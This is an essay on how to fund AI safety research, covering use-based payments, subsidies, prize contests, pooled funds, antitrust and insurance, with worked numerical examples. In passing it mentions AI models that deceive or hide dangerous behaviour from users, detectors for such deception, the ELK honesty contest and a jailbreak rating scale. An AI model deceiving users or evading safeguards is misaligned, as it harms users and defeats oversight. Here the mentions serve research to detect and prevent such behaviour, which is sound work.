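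Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, treat the commitment as a way to solve hold-up and find that the best design differs markedly with the product's stage of development. For safety research, a commitment suits a tool that the funder can already describe, such as a detector that works on any lab's models. The funder would promise a sum for each lab that puts the tool into regular use and cap what rivals pay for it. Such a promise is much harder to write for a finding that nobody has thought of yet.

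Retroactive funding covers that case by paying for past research that has proved useful. The funder doesn't have to predict anything and can judge a finding by what other labs did with it. In 1943, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi proposed replacing patents with rewards of this kind. The weakness, as Whitney discovered, is that officials can easily cut a reward they settle afterward. If labs in the example think the funder is only 50% likely to pay the use rate, they count the 16 as 8 and do 14 units of research.

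The funder can make the promise more believable by placing the money with a trustee in advance and publishing the formula for dividing it. Paying the first few rewards promptly and in full would also help, because future applicants will be watching.

### Subsidizing research instead

A funder could avoid tracing by paying a share of each lab's research costs. In the two-lab example, a subsidy of 56% raises research from 8 units to 18 and costs the funder $90 million per lab, half as much as paying both rates on all research. The subsidy is cheaper because a lab's first units cost little, so the funder's share of that cost is also small.

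The subsidy gives the right result only at the spillover share for which the funder designed it:

| Spillover share β | Best for society | Rates of 2 and 16 | Use rate of 20 alone | 56% cost subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 26 | 13.5 |

Under the subsidy, research falls as leakage rises, because A still loses 4 for each unit that reaches B. A lab that kept everything secret would do 22.5 units at the funder's expense when only 12 are worth doing. A funder that cannot measure a lab's own research might pay a use rate alone, which keeps research much closer to the best amount.

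The funder also cannot tell which labs are good at research. Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva (2022), in *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies*, study a government in this position. The government observes what firms spend on research and what they earn, but not their effort or their skill at turning money into discoveries. If it subsidizes heavy and modest spending equally, a highly skilled firm can imitate a mediocre one and collect the same support with less effort.

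They estimated the model on American firms, using census records matched to patents, and found that an extra dollar of research spending achieves much more in skilled firms. The best policy therefore pays a smaller share of each extra research dollar as a firm's spending grows, and taxes additional profits more lightly at firms that earn more. This favors skilled firms, which gain more from light taxes on profits than from help with their costs.

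Akcigit and colleagues then compared simpler policies with the best possible one. Current American policy, which they approximate as a 19% research subsidy and a 23% tax on profits, achieves 18% of the possible gain. The best flat subsidy and flat tax achieve 89%. A flat tax with a subsidy rate that falls as spending rises achieves 97.3%, and further refinements add almost nothing. The exact percentages depend on the model and on using patent citations to measure a discovery's quality, but the large gain from a simple, well-chosen policy is encouraging.

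A safety funder has no control over profit taxes, but it can reward results through a use payment instead. The funder could cover a generous share of the first few million dollars a lab spends on a project and a smaller share after that, and also pay a use rate on whatever rivals adopt. If the subsidy alone would lead to 12 units, the use rate has to induce only the other 6, so it can be lower, which makes cheating less tempting. This combination is also best for theoretical work, where the subsidy can provide nearly all of the incentive.

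### How labs could cheat, and what to write into the contract

The simplest fraud is reciprocal adoption, in which labs A and B install each other's tools, report heavy use and collect 16 per unit, although neither has become safer. Paying only for the difference between the two labs' use would stop this, but it would also pay nothing when both labs are honest and each uses nine units of the other's research.

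A better defense is a removal test. Outside engineers take a copy of B's system, switch off the method that came from A, and run sealed safety tests. If B's results don't get worse, A receives nothing for that method. The engineers can test a random sample of claims, as long as neither lab knows which ones. The contract should also require both labs to forfeit a full year's payments if they arranged a swap, reward employees who report one, and ban side payments between a lab and its users. Kremer recommends similar rules for buyouts and expects hidden side payments to be among the hardest things to prevent.

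A rival can also cheat by hiding real use, for example by leaving a competitor's tool out of its safety report. If the traced share of B's use drops from a half to a quarter while the funder keeps paying 32 per verified unit, A's incentive falls and A does 14 units of research instead of 18.

Since B is usually in the scheme too, the funder can make B's payments conditional on a complete declaration of what it has used. B then risks losing up to $180 million if it hides its use of A's work. Each lab should deposit dated, sealed descriptions of its findings with the auditor before releasing them. It should do the same for its unpublished work, so that B can show when it reached a result independently. Tying declarations to public events, such as the release of a new model, gives the auditor a fixed date for checking them. A small fee to B for each declared use might help, but a large one would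 give B a reason to help A fake uses.

Labs can game the contract without lying. If the funder pays per installation, labs will build things that are easy to install. Suppose a simple dashboard would attract ten users and give each 0.2 units of safety knowledge, while a difficult training method would attract two users and give each 3 units. The method would produce three times as much safety knowledge, but the dashboard would earn five times the payment. A lab could also bundle a useless tool with popular software. Kremer makes the same point about fixed rewards, using the example of a car maker that attaches a worthless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and claims a reward for every car sold.

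As the formula requires, the funder should therefore pay for the amount of safety knowledge used, not the number of users. Before the work starts, an independent panel can publish a value for each type of improvement, such as a given reduction in missed deception on sealed tests. The removal test can then show how much of that improvement each user got. Publishing the values early limits lobbying, because outsiders can see and challenge an absurd one. Capping the payment for any single finding also helps. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* offers some reassurance, since its model lets inventors inflate their sales to raise the price and still favors some form of buyout in a wide variety of cases.

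Delayed payment weakens a lab's incentive even when everyone is honest. Rivals may need years to adopt a difficult finding, and a lab that discounts the future at 10% a year values a payment of 16 in four years' time at about 11. It would do 15.5 units of research instead of 18. Adding interest, which would raise the rate to 23.4 after four years, solves this for a large lab. A small lab may run out of money before it is paid, so the funder should pay part of the expected sum when an outside team has replicated the finding, and the rest as rivals adopt it.

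A lab could also sell an investor its claim to future payments, but the contract should forbid this until the finding is public and documented. A lab that sells earlier no longer gains when a rival uses its work, but it still loses 4 in the market each time.

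## Running prizes when progress becomes public

A funder can also offer a prize for solving a stated problem, which it can award without knowing how hard the winner worked. In 1795 the French government promised 12,000 francs for a way to preserve food for Napoleon's army. After 15 years of failed experiments, the Parisian chef Nicolas Appert solved the problem by boiling food in airtight containers, according to Columbia Business School's *How to Design a Winning Innovation Contest* (2014).

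This kind of prize has a winner only if somebody solves the problem, whereas a tournament always has one. Contestants have to guess whether a solution exists, and their guesses depend partly on how the others are doing. News of rivals' progress can therefore make them give up or keep going.

### A problem that may have no solution

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, model a contest in which nobody knows at the start whether the problem is solvable. If it is, a contestant who works on it has some chance of success in each period, so every failure makes the contestants more pessimistic about whether it can be solved. The funder cannot see effort and wants only one solution.

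A funder offering a fixed prize has two choices. It can give the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed (winner-takes-all) or divide it equally among all who succeed by the deadline (equal sharing). It can also announce each success immediately (a public contest) or say nothing until the deadline (a hidden contest).

Suppose labs A and B have two years to build a deception detector, and each can make one attempt a year. An attempt costs $6 million and the prize is $40 million. The problem has an 80% chance of being solvable, and if it is, each attempt succeeds 75% of the time. Labs that succeed in the same year split the prize.

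The first attempt is worth making. A expects $25 million if it succeeds, because B will probably have succeeded too. A has a 60% chance of success, so the attempt is worth $15 million on average.

The four contests differ in what A does after a failure. If A knows that B failed too, the chance that the problem is solvable drops to

0.8 × 0.25² / (0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2) = 20%

If A knows only about its own failure, the chance is 50%, and there is a 37.5% chance that B has already succeeded. A second attempt costs another $6 million and brings in, on average:

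| Contest | Return on A's second attempt ($ million) | What A does | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, winner takes all | 3.75 if B failed, 0 if B succeeded | Stops | 75% |
| Public, equal sharing | 3.75 if B failed, 15 if B succeeded | Tries again only if B succeeded | 75%, if neither lab waits |
| Hidden, winner takes all | 2.3 | Stops | 75% |
| Hidden, equal sharing | 8.0 | Tries again | 80% |

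(After two failures, a lab that went on alone would just break even. The table assumes that it stops.)

### Why secrecy needs sharing

In a public contest, the funder cares only about work done before the first success. A winner-takes-all prize gives the largest possible reward for that work, because the first lab to succeed gets all of the money. Sharing the prize would mostly pay labs to repeat a success that has already happened.

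It also gives them a reason to wait. Suppose A secretly skips the first year. If B succeeds, A learns that the problem is solvable and tries for half the prize. If B fails, B assumes A has failed too and gives up, which leaves A alone with a 50% chance that the problem is solvable. A expects to make $9 million by waiting and $8.1 million by starting at once.

Halac and colleagues prove that, with any number of contestants, everyone in a public winner-takes-all contest works until the chance that the problem is solvable falls to c/(λw), where c is the cost of working, λ is the success rate on a solvable problem and w is the prize. No public contest can keep anyone working beyond that point. Adding contestants doesn't raise the chance of a solution, because they all become pessimistic sooner.

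Hiding progress while keeping a winner-takes-all prize weakens A's incentive to try again. If B has already succeeded, A can no longer win the prize, so A's second attempt can pay only if B failed, which is also when the problem is least likely to be solvable.

With equal sharing, the attempt can pay either way. If B has succeeded, the problem is certainly solvable and a try at half the prize is worth $15 million. If B has failed, the attempt is worth $3.75 million. Since A doesn't know which is true, it averages the two:

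0.375 × 15 + 0.625 × 3.75 = 8.0

A therefore tries again even when B has in fact failed, and that is when the funder needs it to.

With two labs, hidden sharing is better whenever λw/2 is greater than c, meaning that a lab would still try if it knew its rival had succeeded. With N labs, it is enough that λw/N is greater than c. In larger contests, the best design among those that never pay a later success more than an earlier one is for the funder to share the prize equally and stay silent until n labs have succeeded, where n is the largest number for which λw/n is at least c. With the figures above, n is 5.

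Hiding progress has no advantage if everyone knows that the problem is solvable, or if the labs' approaches are so different that one lab's failure is no evidence about another's chances. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which the higher total bid always won, so there was no doubt that somebody could win. The experiment compared four rules for what contestants learned about each other halfway through and detected no difference in total bids.

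Secrecy also costs the labs money. In the example, hidden sharing leads to 0.8 extra attempts on average, which cost $4.8 million and raise the chance of a solution by 4.7 percentage points. The extra attempts therefore cost about $102 million per additional solution, so they are worthwhile only if a solution is worth far more to society than the $40 million prize. A safety funder may consider less of this spending wasted, since a second detector might catch deception that the first one misses.

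### A test with poker chips

In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) gave the same problem, with dollars in place of millions, to 56 people from a mostly undergraduate pool in Alaska. Each attempt was a draw from a bag of 20 poker chips, and a green chip meant success. A die roll determined whether the bag held any green chips, with an 80% chance that it did. The prize was $40, and people received $6 for each draw they skipped.

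Participants could only choose whether or not to draw, so effort was all or nothing. Each person made choices for all four contests at five levels of difficulty, with green chips making up 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a good bag. Deck and Kimbrough then paid them for one choice picked at random. Participants earned about $26 on average, plus $5 for arriving on time.

About 93% of people made the first draw when half or three quarters of the chips in a good bag were green. But 66% also did so when only one chip in 20 was green, although in theory nobody should have.

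The results fit the main prediction well. When 75% of the chips in a good bag were green, people who had failed once were about 60 percentage points more likely to draw again under hidden sharing than in a public winner-takes-all contest where both players had failed. As expected, people also copied each other under public sharing. They were 59 points more likely to draw again if the other player had succeeded than if both had failed.

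The theory predicted behavior less well in hidden winner-takes-all contests. Nobody should have drawn again after a failure, since a draw cost $6 and returned only about $2.30 on average. Yet at the 75% level, people were 43 percentage points more likely to draw again than in the public version. Perhaps they considered their own failure but forgot that the other player might already have won, a mistake that would make a second draw seem worth $15.

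Deck and Kimbrough conclude that hidden sharing is the best choice over a wider range than the theory predicts. Part of their evidence is that it did no worse than public winner-takes-all at the 25% level, where the theory predicts that public winner-takes-all does better. That was a very weak test, because few people would notice the difference in incentives. A second draw cost $6, and by the model's formulas it was worth $6.06 at that level in the public contest and $5.86 in the hidden one.

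All participants also faced hidden sharing first, though they could go back and change their answers. Nobody could skip the first draw and take the second, so the experiment did not test waiting. It is good evidence that public failure discourages people who know the odds, but labs would have to guess them.

### When the funder can't keep a secret

Results can get out when labs publish or when their staff talk or change jobs, but a hidden contest can still work despite some leaks. In the example, A will try again after hearing nothing as long as the chance that it would have heard about a success by B is below 58%. Above that level, hearing nothing is strong enough evidence of B's failure that A stops. The limit can be much lower for a harder problem. It is 17% if the problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, attempts on a solvable problem succeed half the time, and each attempt costs $4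 million.

Slow publication helps here because it makes silence harder to interpret. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) cites a survey in which 19.8% of life-science faculty had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Firms also tend to announce achievements but not failed experiments, as *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) points out.

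A rival may see that a lab is still working on a problem but not know what it has found. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) studies players in this position. They never experiment too little and sometimes experiment too much, because one player's continued work suggests possible success and so encourages the others.

Leaking a method does more damage than leaking news of progress. If B can copy A's detector and claim half the prize, B is paid without doing the research and A may lose $20 million. An equal-sharing contest therefore needs proof of independent work, such as the dated, sealed descriptions required for payments based on use.

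If every success becomes public immediately, Halac and colleagues recommend a winner-takes-all prize. The labs in the example will then stop after a joint failure unless the prize is at least $64 million. Offering that much from the start would raise the expected payout to $51 million, compared with $32 million under hidden sharing with the original prize.

A cheaper solution is to start at $40 million and raise the prize to $64 million only if nobody wins in the first year. The expected payout is then $33 million. A could hold back a finished detector to collect the larger prize, but B might win in the meantime. In the example, A expects $25 million if it claims at once and $10 million if it waits. A lab that knew it was years ahead would have more to gain by waiting, so the funder should keep the increase small when one lab is the obvious favorite.

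### What secrecy costs the public

In a hidden contest, outsiders can't use a detector finished in the first year until the end of the second. There is a 75% chance that such a detector exists, and secrecy raises the final chance of a solution only to 80%. Assuming a detector does equal good each year, secrecy is worth the delay only if the detector stays useful for more than 16 years after the deadline. That seems unlikely for a method built around today's AI models.

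For the harder problem, the chance of a solution rises from 37.5% to 47%, and the detector has to stay useful for only four years. So secrecy is easiest to defend when the problem is hard, the contest is short and the solution will last.

Contest rules should require contestants to report some findings immediately, without waiting for any deadline. For example, a contestant who discovers that a model already in use hides dangerous behavior from its users should have to tell the lab that runs the model. The funder can still keep the scores secret, because a report of a danger doesn't reveal whether anyone has solved the prize problem.

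Early disclosure also lets contestants build on one another's partial results, which Halac and colleagues' main model leaves out because a single success solves the whole problem. Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), in *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, divided 733 people into matched groups with different disclosure rules for a programming contest in computational biology. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, disclosing results only at the end led to more entries, more effort and a wider variety of approaches, but contestants spent much of that effort on poor approaches. Innovation Growth Lab suggests disclosing early when a workable approach already exists and only at the end when none does.

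Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analyzed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, including AI benchmarks and programming contests. New records came in bursts, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take. Contestants are therefore often right to get discouraged when there hasn't been a new record for a long time. In Yin and Wang's model, bursts happen because each record gives people something to refine, which they can do only if they can see it.

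A funder can pay for early disclosure separately. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models two competing firms. The first to disclose an intermediate solution earns a reward, and both firms can then use the solution. ARC Prize (2026), a contest for AI systems that play unfamiliar games, rewarded early disclosure with a $37,500 milestone prize for the best open-source entries halfway through. A competing lab would also want compensation for the customers it might lose by helping its rivals.

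### What one AI safety prize achieved

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI model to answer honestly when it knows the answer and people can't check. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that could overcome every counterexample the center had already described, even if the method didn't solve the whole problem.

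Any number of people could win, so one person's prize did not reduce anyone else's. Each person was judged mainly on their best proposal. The center planned to wait until after the deadline to publish summaries of the entries. But if several people submitted similar ideas, it could publish the idea with a reason it failed, and later entries then had to overcome that objection too.

The first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Alignment Research Center eventually received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 top prize, which was for a promising new proposal or one that required a new idea to defeat.

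The organizers were pleased with the number and quality of entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to them. Most, however, followed approaches the organizers had already considered, and the entries resembled one another more than they had expected. Secrecy may have caused some of this duplication, but so may the published report that all the entrants started from. The contest had no comparison group, so it can't show whether more disclosure would have helped. It did attract many people to the problem, which was one of its main aims.

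An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. According to LessWrong, the problems its organizers noted were a lack of prestige and the time it took to run, so the decline in entries may not have been due to discouragement.

Judging was difficult in the ELK contest too, and the center admitted that it had applied slightly different standards in the two halves. For work this open-ended, a funder could instead reward research that is already published. Harms (2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*) did this, awarding $75,000 for research that included work on AI systems that accept correction.

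Prizes are easier to judge when a benchmark can measure success, but AI has made such problems much easier to attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours.

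If attempts in the two-lab contest cost $3 million instead of $6 million, both labs would try again even after a public failure, and the funder would have no reason to hide anything. Cheap attempts also produce more false positives, so the funder should pay only after an independent test. For a fault that a benchmark measures well, a public prize for the first confirmed solution is probably best. Secrecy and several prizes make more sense for a problem like ELK, where people may give up long before anyone knows whether a solution exists.

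## Pooling money between rivals

Prizes and payments for use both require someone to decide who produced a result. That is hard when several labs and universities contributed to a finding, or when nobody can trace how it spread. Rivals can instead fund the research together and share the results. This avoids having to assign credit, but it gives each rival a reason to let the others pay.

### What a pool solves and what it leaves

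Suppose labs A and B agree to share all their findings, which raises the spillover share β in the two-lab example from 0.5 to 1. If each lab still decides alone how much research to do, it cuts its research from 8 units to 6 and ends up with the same 12 units of knowledge as before. Each lab's profit from research rises from $40 million to $54 million because it spends less, but its models are no safer.

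A pool therefore has to set how much each member contributes. If A and B share everything and choose the amount that maximizes their joint profit, each does 12 units of research and holds 24 units of knowledge. If they agreed on the amount but still shared only half, each would do 9 units, compared with the 18 that would be best for society. The pool can also assign the labs different problems to avoid duplication.

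Each lab would still like to do less than it promised. With full sharing, their profits in millions of dollars are:

| | B does 12 units | B does 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| A does 12 units | A 72, B 72 | A 36, B 90 |
| A does 6 units | A 90, B 36 | A 54, B 54 |

A earns $18 million more by cutting back to 6 units, whatever B does. But if B notices after a year and cuts back too, A gains $18 million once and then loses $18 million every year. A pool can therefore survive without penalties if its members expect it to last, but probably not if it is about to close.

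A pool works only if members can see each other's contributions. If labs contributed researchers, a lab could keep its best ones for itself, and nobody could prove it. Money is easier to check, so a pool should collect money and hire its own researchers or fund outside ones.

Even a pool whose members all keep their promises does too little. With full sharing, the best amount for society is 24 units per lab, twice what the members choose, because half the gain from each unit of knowledge goes to customers and the public. A government can correct this by paying part of the pool's costs. The right share is the part of society's gain that the labs don't collect:

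1 − (a − d)/w = 1 − 6/12 = 50%

With half their costs covered, the members would choose 24 units each, and the government would pay $144 million per lab.

### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the largest documented pool of this kind for AI, the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund totaled just over £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences.

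The grants averaged about £450,000 and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The project could also offer computing and advice from the institute's researchers. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that 466 institutions submitted more than 800 applications, so roughly one in 13 succeeded. Experts reviewed the proposals, and the project's advisory board is mostly academics, with one researcher from Google DeepMind.

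OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its grant did not influence the selection and paid for more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This is a good arrangement for a funder that wants its money to add research, because the extra projects were ready to start and short of money, though another backer might have paid for them.

OpenAI also says that labs are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing, but have no special advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work, so a lab has reason to pay outsiders for it. The project's topics include complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. Findings in these fields are hard to trace from one lab to another, so a use payment would work badly.

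Each backer decided for itself how much to give. Google and Meta are not listed as backers, but they can use whatever the researchers publish.

Neither the government's announcement nor the project's website sets out who may use the results. Academic researchers will probably publish most of theirs. But the project also offers private investment for commercial alignment products, so rivals may have to pay for some of what it produces.

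The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026 but appears not to have held it. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar program that year was unlikely. The institute gave no reason there, but it expected to run other academic grant programs. A single round can pay for projects, but a university is unlikely to hire permanent staff based on it.

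### The labs' own fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In October 2023, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the founders and several philanthropies set up a research fund of just over $10 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project was about three quarters the size of this fund.

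An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies pay for the Forum through fees and have representatives on its operating board. The fund's researchers often test the members' models, so the change brought the companies closer to decisions about work that could embarrass them. There is no sign that they have misused this position.

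The fund received over 100 proposals and in December 2025 awarded more than $5 million to 11 organizations (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). It had set the topics in its calls for proposals: biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content. An earlier project, described in the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, produced a test of whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Tests like this suit pooled funding because every lab needs them.

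The fund plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also released a common scale for rating jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that unlock help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until December 21. A funder could use the scale to check whether a new safeguard has reduced the most serious jailbreaks.

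### How carmakers paid for research on their own pollution

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has pooled money from competing companies since 1980. It studies how air pollution affects health, a subject on which carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust each other's science. For most of the institute's history, the EPA has paid about half of the core budget, and companies that sell vehicles and engines in the United States have paid the other half, divided according to their sales.

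The sponsors don't choose the institute's board. One committee of scientists selects and supervises the studies, and a separate committee that had no part in the selection reviews the results. The institute publishes all its findings, including those that show no effect, and makes no policy recommendations.

This independence proved useful in the 1990s, when two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups disputed the results and wanted the data, which contained private medical information. Instead of releasing the data, the researchers let a team chosen by the institute reanalyze it. The team largely confirmed the original findings in 2000.

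| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Each backer decides | Each backer decides | About half from government, half from companies according to sales |
| Who runs it | A government institute | The labs' own forum | A board independent of the sponsors |

The AI Safety Fund could copy the rules on independence without any new law. The funding formula would be harder to copy, because carmakers faced a regulator that could restrict their products. The even split happens to give the right amount of research in the two-lab example, but other values for the public's gain would require a different split.

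### Cooperation between three labs

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow development of its most advanced models. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the cooperation to airlines helping one another on safety. He described joint work on safety measures but did not describe a shared research budget.

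The three companies were also planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run organization that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

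According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how to divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meta and many developers of open models would fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared that the standards would keep competitors out.

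ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed industry-wide coordination and wanted each company to answer for its own products. Days later, Meta signed the White House Accord, under which each company hires an outside auditor. This makes a common standard for auditors more useful.

The body would help a research funder mainly by providing measures that can be written into contracts, through accredited auditors and uniform incident reports. It could also collect contributions for research, but only if labs could not easily leave it. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to their regulator and pay its fees, whereas no law would require labs to join this body.

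### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to AI labs. A lab is legally safe if it pauses development on its own, since it has made no agreement, or if the law requires the pause. A contract between rivals to pause together is risky because a court could see it as a limit on output. If labs agreed not to undercut one another's prices so that all could afford safety research, a court could treat that as price fixing. Rivals therefore can't fund a pool by agreeing to add a surcharge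 for customers.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts apply the rule of reason to research ventures, and a venture that notifies the government faces actual damages instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial and identifies agreements to slow development as the greatest danger.

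Rivals can also share research to avoid competing. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association over an agreement to share pollution-control patents free of charge, alleging that they had used it to avoid racing one another to install the technology. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The two-lab example shows why they might have wanted such a deal. If nothing leaked, labs that maximized their joint profit would each cut research from 10 units to 6.

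Supporters of new legislation worry that labs will avoid working together even when it is legal. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter them. Amodei wants a limited antitrust exemption. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favor a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting labs share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. By mid-September, though, Claims Journal called the chances of any AI proposal passing that year slim.

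Opponents suspect the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused the companies of "asking for barriers to entry". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, instead argues in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI also didn't see the need for an exemption.

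The antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) most often preferred official guidance. One of them warned against letting safety excuse a loss of competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

The government's 2014 statement that companies may share technical information about cyber threats could serve as a model. In September 2026, the Justice Department was considering an update for AI, but no leading lab had yet asked to discuss its concerns, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who bring most antitrust suits.

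Opponents of an antitrust exemption have the better case on research pools. Members of a pool that pays outside researchers and publishes their results have little need to discuss prices, release dates or computing budgets. They can describe the plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The case for new legislation is stronger if labs want to slow down together.

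### Making the pool compulsory through insurance

Trout proposes a law that would require the leading labs to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual insurer that they would own together. An insurer that covers every lab saves money whenever a finding prevents a claim, no matter which lab produced the finding or used it. It therefore has a reason to pay for safety research and spread the results. Because insurance would be compulsory, no lab could avoid paying its share.

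The invented $10 million project from the start of this reference shows why the type of insurer matters. It is worth $12 million to the two labs together and spares the public $4 million of harm from A's models and $2 million from B's. If each lab had its own insurer, one would save $4 million in claims and the other $2 million, so neither would pay for the project. An ordinary company that insured both labs would save $6 million, which is less than the project costs. A mutual run for its members' benefit would count the labs' $12 million as well as the $6 million in claims, so it would fund the project.

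Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover only itself, because a captive would have no reason to make other labs safer. Trout finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party clearly liable, without victims having to prove that it was careless.

The plan's greatest weakness is the limit on what a policy pays. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and the insurer would pay at most $5 billion, the insurer considers only a twentieth of the benefit of preventing it. If the disaster would also destroy the insurer, it has even less reason to care about the full loss.

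Insurance also creates moral hazard. An insurer can counter this with inspections and higher premiums for careless labs, but there are no past AI catastrophes to base those premiums on. Trout acknowledges that some insurers in other industries have charged too little to win customers, or have encouraged box-checking instead of safety. A single mutual wouldn't have to compete on price, but its members could vote for low premiums and a tiny research budget. A government that adopted the plan would therefore need to set a minimum for research spending and have regulators approve the inspection rules.

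### Terms for a pool

Labs should contribute in proportion to their revenue, under a rule that relies as little as possible on goodwill. If a pool spends $100 million a year and a government pays half, three labs with 50%, 30% and 20% of the members' combined revenue would pay $25 million, $15 million and $10 million. They should deposit several years' contributions in advance with a trustee, and a lab that leaves should forfeit what remains of its deposit. The agreement must also let members do as much safety research of their own as they like, or the pool could become a way to limit that research.

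Access for non-members is the most difficult term, because opening the results can reduce how much research the members want to do. Suppose a third lab, C, competes with A and B, and each lab loses 4 when any rival gains a unit of knowledge. If A and B share everything with each other but keep C out, they each choose to do 12 units of research. If they also let C use everything for free, A and B each lose another 4 per unit and choose to do only 4 units each. If C joins and the three maximize their joint profit, each does 6 units. The closed pool does the most research per member partly because its members hope to take C's customers, which is also why a regulator might object.

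A public funder can keep the results open by paying the pool $8 million for each unit C uses. This covers what A and B lose and brings their research back to 12 units each. Without that money, the pool should let any lab join under the same formula. In either case, universities and small companies that don't compete with the members should have free access, since their use costs the members almost nothing.

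The pool should publish everything it pays for except findings that would help someone cause harm. It should also publish failed experiments so that other researchers don't repeat them. A panel with no employees of member organizations should decide what to withhold and review each decision after a fixed time. Members could see results a few months early in return for their money.

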